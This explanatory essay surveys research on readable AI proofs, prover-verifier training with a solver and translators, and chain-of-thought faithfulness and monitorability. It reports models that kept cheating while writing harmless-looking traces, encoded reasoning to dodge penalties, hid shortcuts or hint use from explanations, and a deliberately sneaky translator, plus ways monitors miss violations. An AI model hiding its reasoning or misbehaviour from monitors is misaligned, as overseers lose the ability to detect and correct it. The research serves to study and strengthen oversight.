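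*Slopocalypse*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics department website, complains that the collection is disorganized and asks for readable write-ups. Better organization would help people find a paper, but not follow its argument.

These are individual reactions, and readers who gave up may have been more likely to comment than those who succeeded. Research papers by people can also be hard to read. Daniel Litt, a mathematician quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, described one of his own as 94 pages of extremely dense mathematics for experts. A fair test would give specialists human and AI papers on problems of similar difficulty and measure how well they find mistakes and explain the main ideas.

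A paper that is hard to read may still contain an important result. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says in Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* that one of the proofs would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal, among the highest honors in mathematics.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the release on broader grounds. They argue that a theorem becomes part of mathematics only after people have read it, criticized it, generalized it and absorbed it into their own work. This takes scarce attention, so hundreds of dense manuscripts can make the valuable ones harder to find. Formal checking in Lean weakens part of this argument, because readers who trust it can spend less time looking for errors. They still have to work out why the theorem is true and where else the method might apply, and a list of valid steps may not help much with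 either.

Some newer proofs are harder to check because of their length. Later in October, OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework used in physics. The Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that OpenAI is withholding it while a committee of five physicists checks whether it is correct.

OpenAI has promised clearer exposition in future releases, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. People have already done some of this work. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that staff helped prepare the 249 pages of manuscripts for the ten August results. People also edited the October release's paper on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, to make it more readable.

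## 2026: one model solves and another explains

People had to edit some of OpenAI's 2026 manuscripts to make them readable. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues suggested giving this kind of work to a second model, so that the first wouldn't lose accuracy by having to solve a problem and explain the solution in the same text.

They also left the working alone for safety, because a model rewarded in training for how its working looks may learn to hide what it intends to do.

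Yegon Kim and Juho Lee of KAIST, a South Korean university, tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

### A solver and two translators

The solver learns from an answer grader, and its weights stay fixed after training. The translator reads a problem and the solver's solution, then writes a new solution for the verifier. The translator's reward depends on keeping the solver's answer and convincing the verifier.

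The same model also acts as a sneaky translator, which tries to get the verifier to accept a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give it the true answer, because otherwise it would have to solve the problem to identify which answer to avoid. It can copy the solver's reasoning or make up its own.

When the solver is wrong, the ordinary translator must also present a wrong answer. A good verifier should reject it, which would warn a reader not to trust the solver on that problem.

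### Completeness without correctness

Kim and Lee drop the 2024 requirement that the prover solve every problem correctly. In their definition, completeness only requires that

if c(x, z) = 1, then v(x, z) = 1,

where z is the prover's solution to problem x, c records whether its final answer is correct, and v is the verifier's score.

Suppose a translator answers 57 of 100 problems correctly, and the verifier accepts those 57 solutions and rejects the other 43. This outcome fails the 2024 definition because the prover made mistakes, but it satisfies the new one.

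The new definition also has a trivial solution. If the prover is always wrong and the verifier rejects everything, the pair is complete and sound, so accuracy has to come from the solver.

Soundness is stricter than before because it covers any incorrect text, not just solutions from provers of the same model family. But the only mistakes in the verifier's training are still those the two translators make.

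### The theorem

As in the 2024 game, the theorem requires the reward to put fitting the role first and being convincing second. The ordinary translator fits its role by keeping the solver's answer, and the sneaky translator does so by giving a wrong answer.

Kim and Lee prove that a verifier and translator belong to an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first if and only if

- the translator always keeps the solver's answer, and
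- the verifier and translator are complete and sound.

The proof of one direction starts with a pair that has these properties. The translation gets full marks when the solver is right and 0 when the solver is wrong. The translator can't improve on that 0, because every wrong answer scores 0 and switching to the right answer would break its role and score even lower. The sneaky translator can't score above 0 for the same reason. Since the verifier also makes no mistakes, nobody gains by changing strategy.

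In the other direction, the verifier's rule must make no errors on the texts it receives. If the translator changed the solver's answer, it would get a higher reward by keeping it. If any wrong solution could score above 0, the sneaky translator would get a higher reward by submitting it.

Like the 2024 theorem, this one assumes a perfect verifier. It also puts no condition on the steps, so a translator could ignore the solver's method completely and still satisfy it, as long as the answers agreed.

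### How the training worked

Kim and Lee used 16,000 problems from an enlarged version of GSM8K, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translators. The solver and translators all started from Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter chat model from 2023. The verifier started from Qwen2-1.5B, which has about a fifth as many parameters but is a year newer, so it may not have been much worse at school arithmetic. Using a verifier with 0.5 billion parameters led to only limited improvements in how readable the samples looked.

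Training ran for eight rounds. As in 2024, each round began with fresh copies of the models, and the verifier learned from both old and new texts. Each round's texts had twice the weight of the previous round's, so the verifier trained mostly on recent attacks.

For each solver solution, the translator wrote a group of four texts in one role. The algorithm subtracted the group's average score from each text's score and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. Raw scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 would become relative scores of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The table gives the rewards if all four texts fit their role.

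| Relative score | Translator, solver right | Translator, solver wrong | Sneaky translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 | 1.34 | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| −0.45 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| −1.34 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

A text that doesn't fit its role earns −2, however convincing it is.

The middle column departs from the theorem, which requires more convincing texts to earn more. This is presumably meant to stop the translator from learning to defend the solver's mistakes, but it works only partly. The most convincing text for a wrong answer earns −1.34, while the two least convincing earn −2, so training still discourages the texts a verifier could most easily reject.

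### Accuracy with and without the split

Kim and Lee tested the models on 1,024 problems they had held back from training.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Their version of the 2024 game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so it lost almost none of the solver's accuracy. Keeping the answer was easy because the translator's prompt included it, along with an instruction to end with it. The result shows that splitting the work can remove the legibility tax, but it gives little evidence about whether the new explanations are good.

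The single prover did much worse. It gained 12.7 percentage points over the untrained model, about a quarter of the solver's gain, whereas the helpful prover in 2024 achieved half the gain of the answer-trained one. Kim and Lee had changed several parts of the 2024 method, which makes the two experiments hard to compare. They

- used different models, prompts and a different learning algorithm;
- divided the verifier's scores by their standard deviation;
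- trained the verifier on individual solutions instead of comparisons; and
- gave the sneaky prover the true answer.

They changed the scores and the sneaky prover because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped this baseline in round 4, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one.

The single prover had another disadvantage because it had to solve the problem and explain it in one text, while the two-model system wrote a separate text for each task. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this lack of separate reasoning may have been another main cause of the tax. A fairer baseline would let one model reason privately before writing its solution for the verifier. If that model matched the solver's accuracy, avoiding the tax would not require a separate translator.

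Their evidence for improved legibility comes from their own reading of samples and from the sneaky translator taking longer to find convincing mistakes in the second round than in the first. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

### Wordy explanations became shorter

The 2024 prover first wrote a terse solution to the problem about Shawna's father, and later a longer one. Kim and Lee's translator changed in the opposite way. It started out wordy, as chat-tuned models often do, and its texts generally became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

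In the published example, people borrowed 42 library books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The untrained translator takes about 195 words to reach the right answer, 168. It writes that it will identify the given information, lists it, and then writes that it will use it. After eight rounds, the translator uses about 95 words.

Together, the experiments suggest that training against a verifier has no fixed effect on length. A model that omits useful steps can gain by adding them, and one that pads its explanations may lose nothing by shortening them. But the models, prompts and verifiers all differed, and the detailed comparison rests on one displayed problem from each experiment. A better test would be to train a terse model and a wordy one against the same verifier and see whether their solutions end up at a similar length.

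### The missing addition

The shorter solution to the library problem left out some content as well as padding. The table shows the calculations in four of the published texts, with approximate word counts.

| | Yesterday | Today | Total | Final answer | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained solver | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 | 110 |
| Translator, round 0 | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | 42 + 126 = 168 | 168 | 195 |
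| Translator, round 8 | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | Missing | 168 | 95 |
| Sneaky translator, round 8 | 42 | 3 × 42 = 126 | Missing | 126 | 80 |

The solver had written out the addition, but the trained translator removed it. The translator calculates 42 and 126, then gives 168 as the answer without showing that it is their sum. It left out this step even though it was prompted to explain every step and avoid logical leaps.

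The sneaky translator's text gives the same two numbers but has 126 as its answer. The steps in this sample don't show which answer is right, so a reader has to return to the question, notice the words "in total", and add the numbers. That isn't hard here, but it is the step on which the two answers differ.

If anything, the wrong solution looks tidier, because its answer matches its last calculation. A reader who checked only that the answer followed from the line above would accept 126 and question 168. The mistake is also a natural one, since the untrained solver gave 126 too.

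Kim and Lee describe the round 8 translation as getting straight to the point and note that the sneaky text never combines the two numbers. They published no verifier scores for these texts, so it is unclear whether the verifier scored the correct one higher.

The translator may have omitted the addition because the verifier could compute 42 + 126 itself. The verifier could then judge the answer without seeing that step, and the reward would do little to encourage the translator to include it. The verifier's training labels also depended only on the final answer, so a correct answer with a missing step still counted as correct. A verifier that can't solve the problem unaided would be a better guide to what a weaker reader needs.

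### The case for leaving the working alone

If translation preserves the solver's accuracy on harder problems, developers could train models to reason in whatever way works best and still give readers an orderly solution. Without changing the solver, they could also train translators for different readers, such as one that shows a child every partial product and another that gives a mathematician only the main idea.

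The other advantage is that no one rewards the solver for making its reasoning look good. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews experiments in which such rewards backfired. In one, developers penalized bad reasoning in the trace, and the model kept cheating while writing harmless-looking text. In another, they penalized specific words, and the model learned to encode its reasoning.

Kim and Lee's method fixes the solver's weights before the translator's training starts, so that training can't change the solver. Many reasoning models write the trace and the worked solution with the same weights, so training the solution could also change the trace. A fixed solver may still write working that is hard to read, because it was already trained with an answer grader, and the reasoning of earlier models became muddled under that kind of reward.

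Some training on the trace may make monitoring easier. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep information about its output in the trace, without specifying which behaviors a monitor will look for. Monitors that read the traces became better at predicting safety-related behavior on three benchmarks. The risk may therefore depend on what the reward encourages. Penalizing visible misbehavior creates an incentive to hide it, whereas a reward for informative traces encourages the model to write more of what a monitor could use.

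### When the explanation leaves out the working

The main objection to a separate explainer is that its text may not describe how the solver reached the answer. Kim and Lee prompt the translator to use exactly the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward checks only whether the two answers agree. They call the translator faithful only in the sense that its answer matches the solver's.

Faithfulness in the usual sense also requires that the trace affect the answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) describes one test of this, which is to change a step in the trace and see whether the answer changes. A translation can't pass this test because the solver finishes before the translator writes anything. At best, the translation accurately describes working that did affect the answer.

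This may not matter for a mathematical proof, which a reader can check without knowing how the solver found it. The objection is more serious when the reader wants to know why a model chose an action, since a sound argument for the action may leave out the model's real reason.

Models leave much of their reasoning out of their final solutions even without a separate translator. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) sorted the steps in traces and final solutions with a scheme teachers use to classify kinds of thinking. Steps that evaluate earlier work made up 18.8% of the traces but only 5.4% of the final solutions, which consisted mostly of recalling facts and applying methods. This makes the solutions easier to follow, but they don't show where the model was uncertain or which approaches it abandoned.

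Some explanations omit what influenced the answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. The models chose the wrong answer suggested by the hint 10,506 times. Young then searched their traces and final answers for words related to the hint.

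| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Both trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Neither | 11.8% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |

The share of cases in which only the trace contained such words was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. Models swayed by a hint usually mentioned it in both the trace and the final explanation if it was a professor's opinion, but were much more likely to leave it out of the explanation if it was a leaked answer.

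A keyword search is a rough test because it can miss paraphrases, and keywords such as "source" and "pattern" could appear for unrelated reasons. A trace thousands of tokens long also has more chances to contain a keyword than a short answer does, so the true gap could be smaller than it appears in the table.

### Summaries in place of traces

Users of many commercial models never see the trace, so they can't compare the explanation with it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, explains that a different model writes the summary of Claude's reasoning. No setting returns the original text, and newer models hide the summary unless the developer asks for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. By contrast, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral show users the raw reasoning, according to *When the Chain Breaks* (2026).

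Like the translator's texts, these summaries may be a second model's explanation of the first one's work. But the translator has to convince a verifier that the answer is right, while a summary is meant to give a shorter account of the reasoning. A good summary can therefore leave out the step a reader would need to check the answer.

Anthropic says that its summaries preserve the key ideas and that withholding the full reasoning helps prevent misuse. Outsiders have little evidence on the first claim because they can't normally read the traces. In a small comparison, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that summaries were about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning. In 9 of 18 traces, the hidden reasoning gave the answer before deriving it, and a summary could easily hide that order.

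Even an accurate summary may not help people much. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those on the LSAT. Some saw only a model's answer, some saw its full trace first, and some saw a summary beside the answer. People with the summary performed about as well as those who saw only the answer.

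## 2025 to 2026: what readable reasoning shows about how an answer was reached

A reader of a full trace still has to work out which steps affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that twice doubted its own work on a geometry problem. It first wondered whether it had set the problem up wrongly, and later whether it had the wrong coordinates for point A. The two sentences look equally important, but only the second changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct. The second doubt exposed a sign error and raised that chance from about 52% to 94%.

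### Measuring the effect of a step

Du and colleagues measured these chances by having the model finish the same solution many times. They cut the text just before a step, sampled 50 continuations, and counted how many ended in the original answer. They then did the same with the step included. The step's effect, which they call its advantage, is

P(same answer, with the step) − P(same answer, without it).

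For the doubt about point A, this is 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42.

Fifty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 50% both times, the two estimates typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance. The researchers therefore looked for lasting shifts along the whole solution. They called a step consequential only if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed the probability by more than 10 points.

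The study tested small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family on six sets of mathematics problems, mostly with reasoning mode off. In the smallest model's solutions, only about 2% of steps were consequential. The share was even lower with reasoning mode on.

A step can have no measured effect and still be necessary. In the problem about 23 rows of 17 seats, a capable model will write 23 × 17 = 391 in nearly every continuation. Its chance of reaching 376 is close to 100% whether or not the line has been written yet, so the line's advantage is about zero, even if the model needs the 391. The measure identifies the points where a solution could have gone differently, and these may be a small share of the steps the solution needs.

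In 24% of the smallest model's solutions, the chance of a correct answer stayed above one half from the first step to the last. With reasoning mode on, the share was 61%. Du and colleagues conclude that reasoning mode helps mainly because more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But the continuations they sampled included written reasoning, so the model may have been likely to succeed only because it was going to write the steps.

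### Finding the important steps by reading

Du and colleagues then tested whether a reader could identify the consequential steps from the text alone. They used four Qwen models of different sizes as readers, and tested each one before and after training it on solutions whose steps had known effects.

The table shows how often the trained readers were right about the 0.5% of steps they considered most important. Because the measured effects are noisy, even a perfect reader would appear to make some mistakes. The researchers estimated the highest accuracy this noise allows by using half of the continuations to predict the results from the other half.

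| | Solutions with wrong answers | Solutions with right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Problem sets used in training | 55–60% | 8–16% |
| Estimated limit | about 61% | 72% |
| A new problem set | 55–72% | 18–29% |
| Estimated limit | about 62% | 56% |

Choosing steps at random would be correct about 2% of the time, so the readers had also learned something about right answers. When they had to choose more steps, their results for wrong answers fell to about half the limit. Without the extra training, even the best reader did far worse.

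The difference may arise partly because an obvious mistake is easier to spot than a good idea. The location of the steps may also explain some of it. In solutions with wrong answers, the step that mattered was often the one that stated the final answer, because models without reasoning mode often seem to invent an answer at the end. A reader could find many of these steps by choosing the last line. In correct solutions, the steps most likely to matter were those in which the model expressed doubt or checked its work, and the geometry example shows that a useful doubt can look much like a useless one.

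The text may also lack the information a reader needs. "Let x be the width" could be the turning point for a model that rarely uses algebra, but routine for one that always starts this way. To tell the difference, the reader has to know what the model would otherwise have written. A larger reader can't recover information that isn't in the text, and the smallest trained reader did about as well as the largest on the familiar problem sets.

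The experiment tested small models on mathematics and involved no people, so it doesn't show how well an expert would do. It does give a reason to be careful with verifiers that score individual steps, because they may reward steps that sound important instead of steps that helped.

### When a hint decides the answer

Hint tests like Young's can also show how often a trace leaves out what influenced the answer. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. According to the same article, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can influence the written steps without being explicitly mentioned in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures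 of faithfulness.

A model can also mention a hint in its trace when the trace itself has little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave the smallest Qwen model, with reasoning mode on, 100 personal stories and asked whether the writer was in the wrong, as most people thought. When they added a hint suggesting the opposite, the share of the model's answers that matched the hint rose from 37% to 95%. The share of traces with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%. So in most cases the hint had settled the answer before the reasoning began, and no later sentence changed it much, including any that mentioned the hint.

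### The case for leaving traces alone

Traces are an incomplete record, but they can be useful for oversight. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers monitor them alongside other safety methods, while accepting that some misbehavior will go unnoticed. They also think the ability to monitor traces may be fragile, and ask developers to consider how their training and design decisions will affect it. The paper's endorsers include Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever.

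The main argument against rewarding a trace for how it looks comes from experiments like those described earlier, in which models kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Such a reward can be the same whether the model behaves better or only writes better-looking text, so the trace may stop being useful to a monitor when the model misbehaves.

Google's safety card for its model Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small experimental run with this kind of pressure. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end, and signs of shortcuts in its solutions became more common. In a comparable run where the grader had no access to the trace, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The comparison is good evidence that pressure on the trace caused the model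 to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned, though it comes from one small run that was not part of any released model.

OpenAI has committed to not training directly on the reasoning traces of its leading models. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls trace monitoring fragile and recommends that developers publish evaluations of it.

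However, hiding the trace from the grader doesn't fully protect it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes two ways that rewarding only the output can still change the trace. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. And because the answer follows from the trace, a safe-looking trace may make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes a remedy for each effect and reports that they improve both monitorability and task performance over ordinary training. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds two more threats, flawed rewards and accidental leaks of the trace into the grading.

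The benefit of reading a trace also varies. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading traces can be far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and outputs. But Exame reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full traces. OpenAI didn't explain why the monitor did worse with the traces or publish the number of records. The traces may have given the monitor plausible excuses for actions it would otherwise have flagged.

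### Rewarding traces for being informative

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, argues the opposite, that developers who train models to behave well should also train them to write traces that a monitor can use. Ordinary training shapes a trace only to produce a good answer, so the trace may not contain what a monitor needs.

The researchers' method rewards a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model writes several traces and outputs for one prompt. For each output o, the algorithm calculates how probable the model would find it after its own trace z, and after each of the other traces. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the reward is

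log P(o | x, z) − log (average of P(o | x, z′) over all the traces z′),

where x is the prompt. In this invented example, the model has written four traces, and the output is the single letter B.

| | P(B) after its own trace | Average P(B) over all four traces | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traces point to different answers | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.98 |
| The traces are all equally vague | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

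In the first row, a reader of the trace would learn a good deal about which answer to expect. In the second, the trace adds nothing to what the reader could already infer from the prompt. The reward doesn't depend on whether B is correct, and no monitor reads the trace, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would overlook.

The formula alone would allow a private code. The model could learn to write about the weather whenever it was going to answer B, and this would earn the same reward as an honest derivation. Training therefore adds a penalty when the same trace leads the trained model and the original model to different outputs. If a remark about the weather wouldn't have led the original model to B, the trained model is penalized for answering B after it. The reward is also capped for traces that are already informative, so training focuses on the vaguest ones.

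To test the method on compressed traces, the researchers first trained GPT-OSS-120B to reason more briefly. A language model graded each trace on the coverage and legibility scales of Emmons and colleagues, and the researchers combined the two grades as the square root of their product. On GPQA Diamond, the average combined grade fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained this briefer model with the new reward.

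| Test questions | Lost monitorability recovered | Token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 56.3% | 80.2% |
| MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects) | 42.4% | 82.2% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 23.6% | 72.5% |

On GPQA Diamond, this brought the average back to about 3.66. It recovered over half of the loss in score but added back only a fifth of the tokens saved, so compression had removed much text whose absence did not lower the grader's score. The recovery was smaller on the other two sets, which resembled the training questions less closely.

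The researchers also applied Du and colleagues' method for measuring the effects of steps. After the new training, 41.9% of the compressed model's traces on GPQA Diamond contained a consequential passage, up from 37.4%. The uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so this is weak evidence that the traces had more influence on the answers.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, an earlier paper by Anwar and colleagues, shows that shared information between trace and output is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract the information or may apply the wrong standard to it. The 2026 tests also used models whose traces the researchers had deliberately made worse, so it isn't known whether the method would fix problems that arise on their own in stronger models.

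Other researchers do use a judge in training. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), one copy of a fixed model reads the trace and predicts whether the answer will show a certain behavior, and another checks the answer for it. The trained model earns 4 points when both find the behavior, loses 2 when they disagree, and gets nothing when both find it absent, so it can earn more by showing the behavior openly than by avoiding it. The paper warns that the reward doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its general accuracy. The method also trains the model to satisfy a particular judge, which Anwar and colleagues wanted to avoid.

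The two sides agree that penalizing a model for what it admits is risky, but disagree about whether any reward on the trace is safe enough. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* suggests that this depends on whether the trace reward conflicts with the output reward. In one test, a model had to follow a series of coin flips and give the final state. If the trace reward favors recording each flip, doing so also helps the model get the right answer, so both rewards encourage useful text. If the output requires reasoning that the trace reward penalizes, the model has an incentive to keep that reasoning out of the trace. Even if a reward for informative traces doesn't conflict with the output reward, it is still direct training on the trace, which OpenAI's commitment rules out.

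### Control over the trace

A reader has less reason to treat a trace as a by-product of a model's reasoning if the model can rewrite it on request. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this ability that combines questions from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. The current leading models followed these instructions in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.2 used the forbidden word "XOR", noticed its mistake, and then used the word four more times. Models followed such instructions much more often in their final answers, in 37.8% to 69.3% of cases.

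GPT-6 Astra did far better. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures from its system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model:

| Model | Instructions about the trace followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

All three figures are for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens. This matters because models follow instructions less reliably over longer traces, so a model that wrote less could seem to have more control. GPT-6 Astra now follows instructions in its trace about as well as the models in the March study did in their answers, although the tests may differ in length.

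Newer models having more control explains only part of the increase. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, still scores higher than every current one, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet. How companies train their models may therefore matter more than how old the models are.

Reinforcement learning can apparently increase or decrease this ability. In the March study, the score of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control.

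These findings are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. The OLMo model was rewarded for correct mathematics and not for following instructions about its writing, so its habit of following them could fade. Leading models also train on many other tasks, some of which presumably reward following detailed instructions. Since the same weights produce the trace and the answer, the skill could carry over from one to the other, as the habit of writing safe-looking answers can. Model-generated examples could have a similar effect if the model that wrote them was already good at following instructions. This explanation is a guess, but developers could test it by training copies of one model on mathematics alone and on a broader mixture, then comparing their control over traces of the same length.

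Writing in lowercase is also very different from concealing a plan. It is unclear how far this control helps models evade oversight. Inc. Russia reports that models with more of it were no better at evading oversight in OpenAI's separate tests, but the GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes that model as better than its predecessor in some tests.

### Reasoning without written steps

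A model may also have less to write down. The November study found that the better a base model predicts the next token, as measured by its perplexity (lower is better), the more the finished model can do without a written trace.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports log-perplexity scores published by OpenAI of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open mathematics problems. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for the recent model.

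Better prediction may require more calculation inside the model. If the training text contains "23 × 17 = 391" with no working, a model can reliably predict "391" only if it can find the product without writing anything down. As it improves at such predictions, it needs written steps for fewer problems. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence of a strong correlation between lower perplexity and greater ability to solve problems without written reasoning. Models with lower perplexity also tend to be larger and newer, so the correlation alone doesn't show that better prediction is the cause.

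A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out. OpenAI calls the ability to solve problems this way and the ability to control the trace imperfect proxies for monitorability. Still, it expects the two abilities together to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their traces.

### Architectures that think more per token

Some new designs let a model do more computation before it writes each token. A looped transformer, for example, passes each token through the same layers several times. draganover cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra uses this design.

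The number of layers a model runs per token affects how much of its reasoning has to appear in the text. As a simplified example, suppose a problem takes 150 steps that depend on one another, and each layer can carry out one. A model with 60 layers has to spread the work over at least three tokens, so some intermediate results appear in the text. If it passes through those layers three times per token, it can do up to 180 steps per token and write only the answer. A model that stopped after 20 layers would need at least eight tokens.

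The main arguments for doing more computation per token are cost and capability, since loops let a model do more without adding weights or writing a longer trace. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI earlier found that a smaller model with a long trace can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

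*Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes the reverse, training models to stop computing early on tokens that are easy to predict, so that they do less hidden computation and have to write out more of their reasoning. The researchers expect this to make models more verbose and easier to monitor. But the extra text would help only if it contained the reasoning that mattered to the answer, and Du and colleagues found that a reader may not be able to tell which part that was.

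The disagreement therefore depends on how much accuracy or money a readable trace is worth, and whether something else could replace it. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal activity. Until a replacement exists, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to agree not to cross limits based partly on perplexity. Outsiders would find it hard to check how much monitorability is lost in the meantime. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers publish four indicators, covering the quality of traces and how much traces help monitors. It audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none of them published all four.
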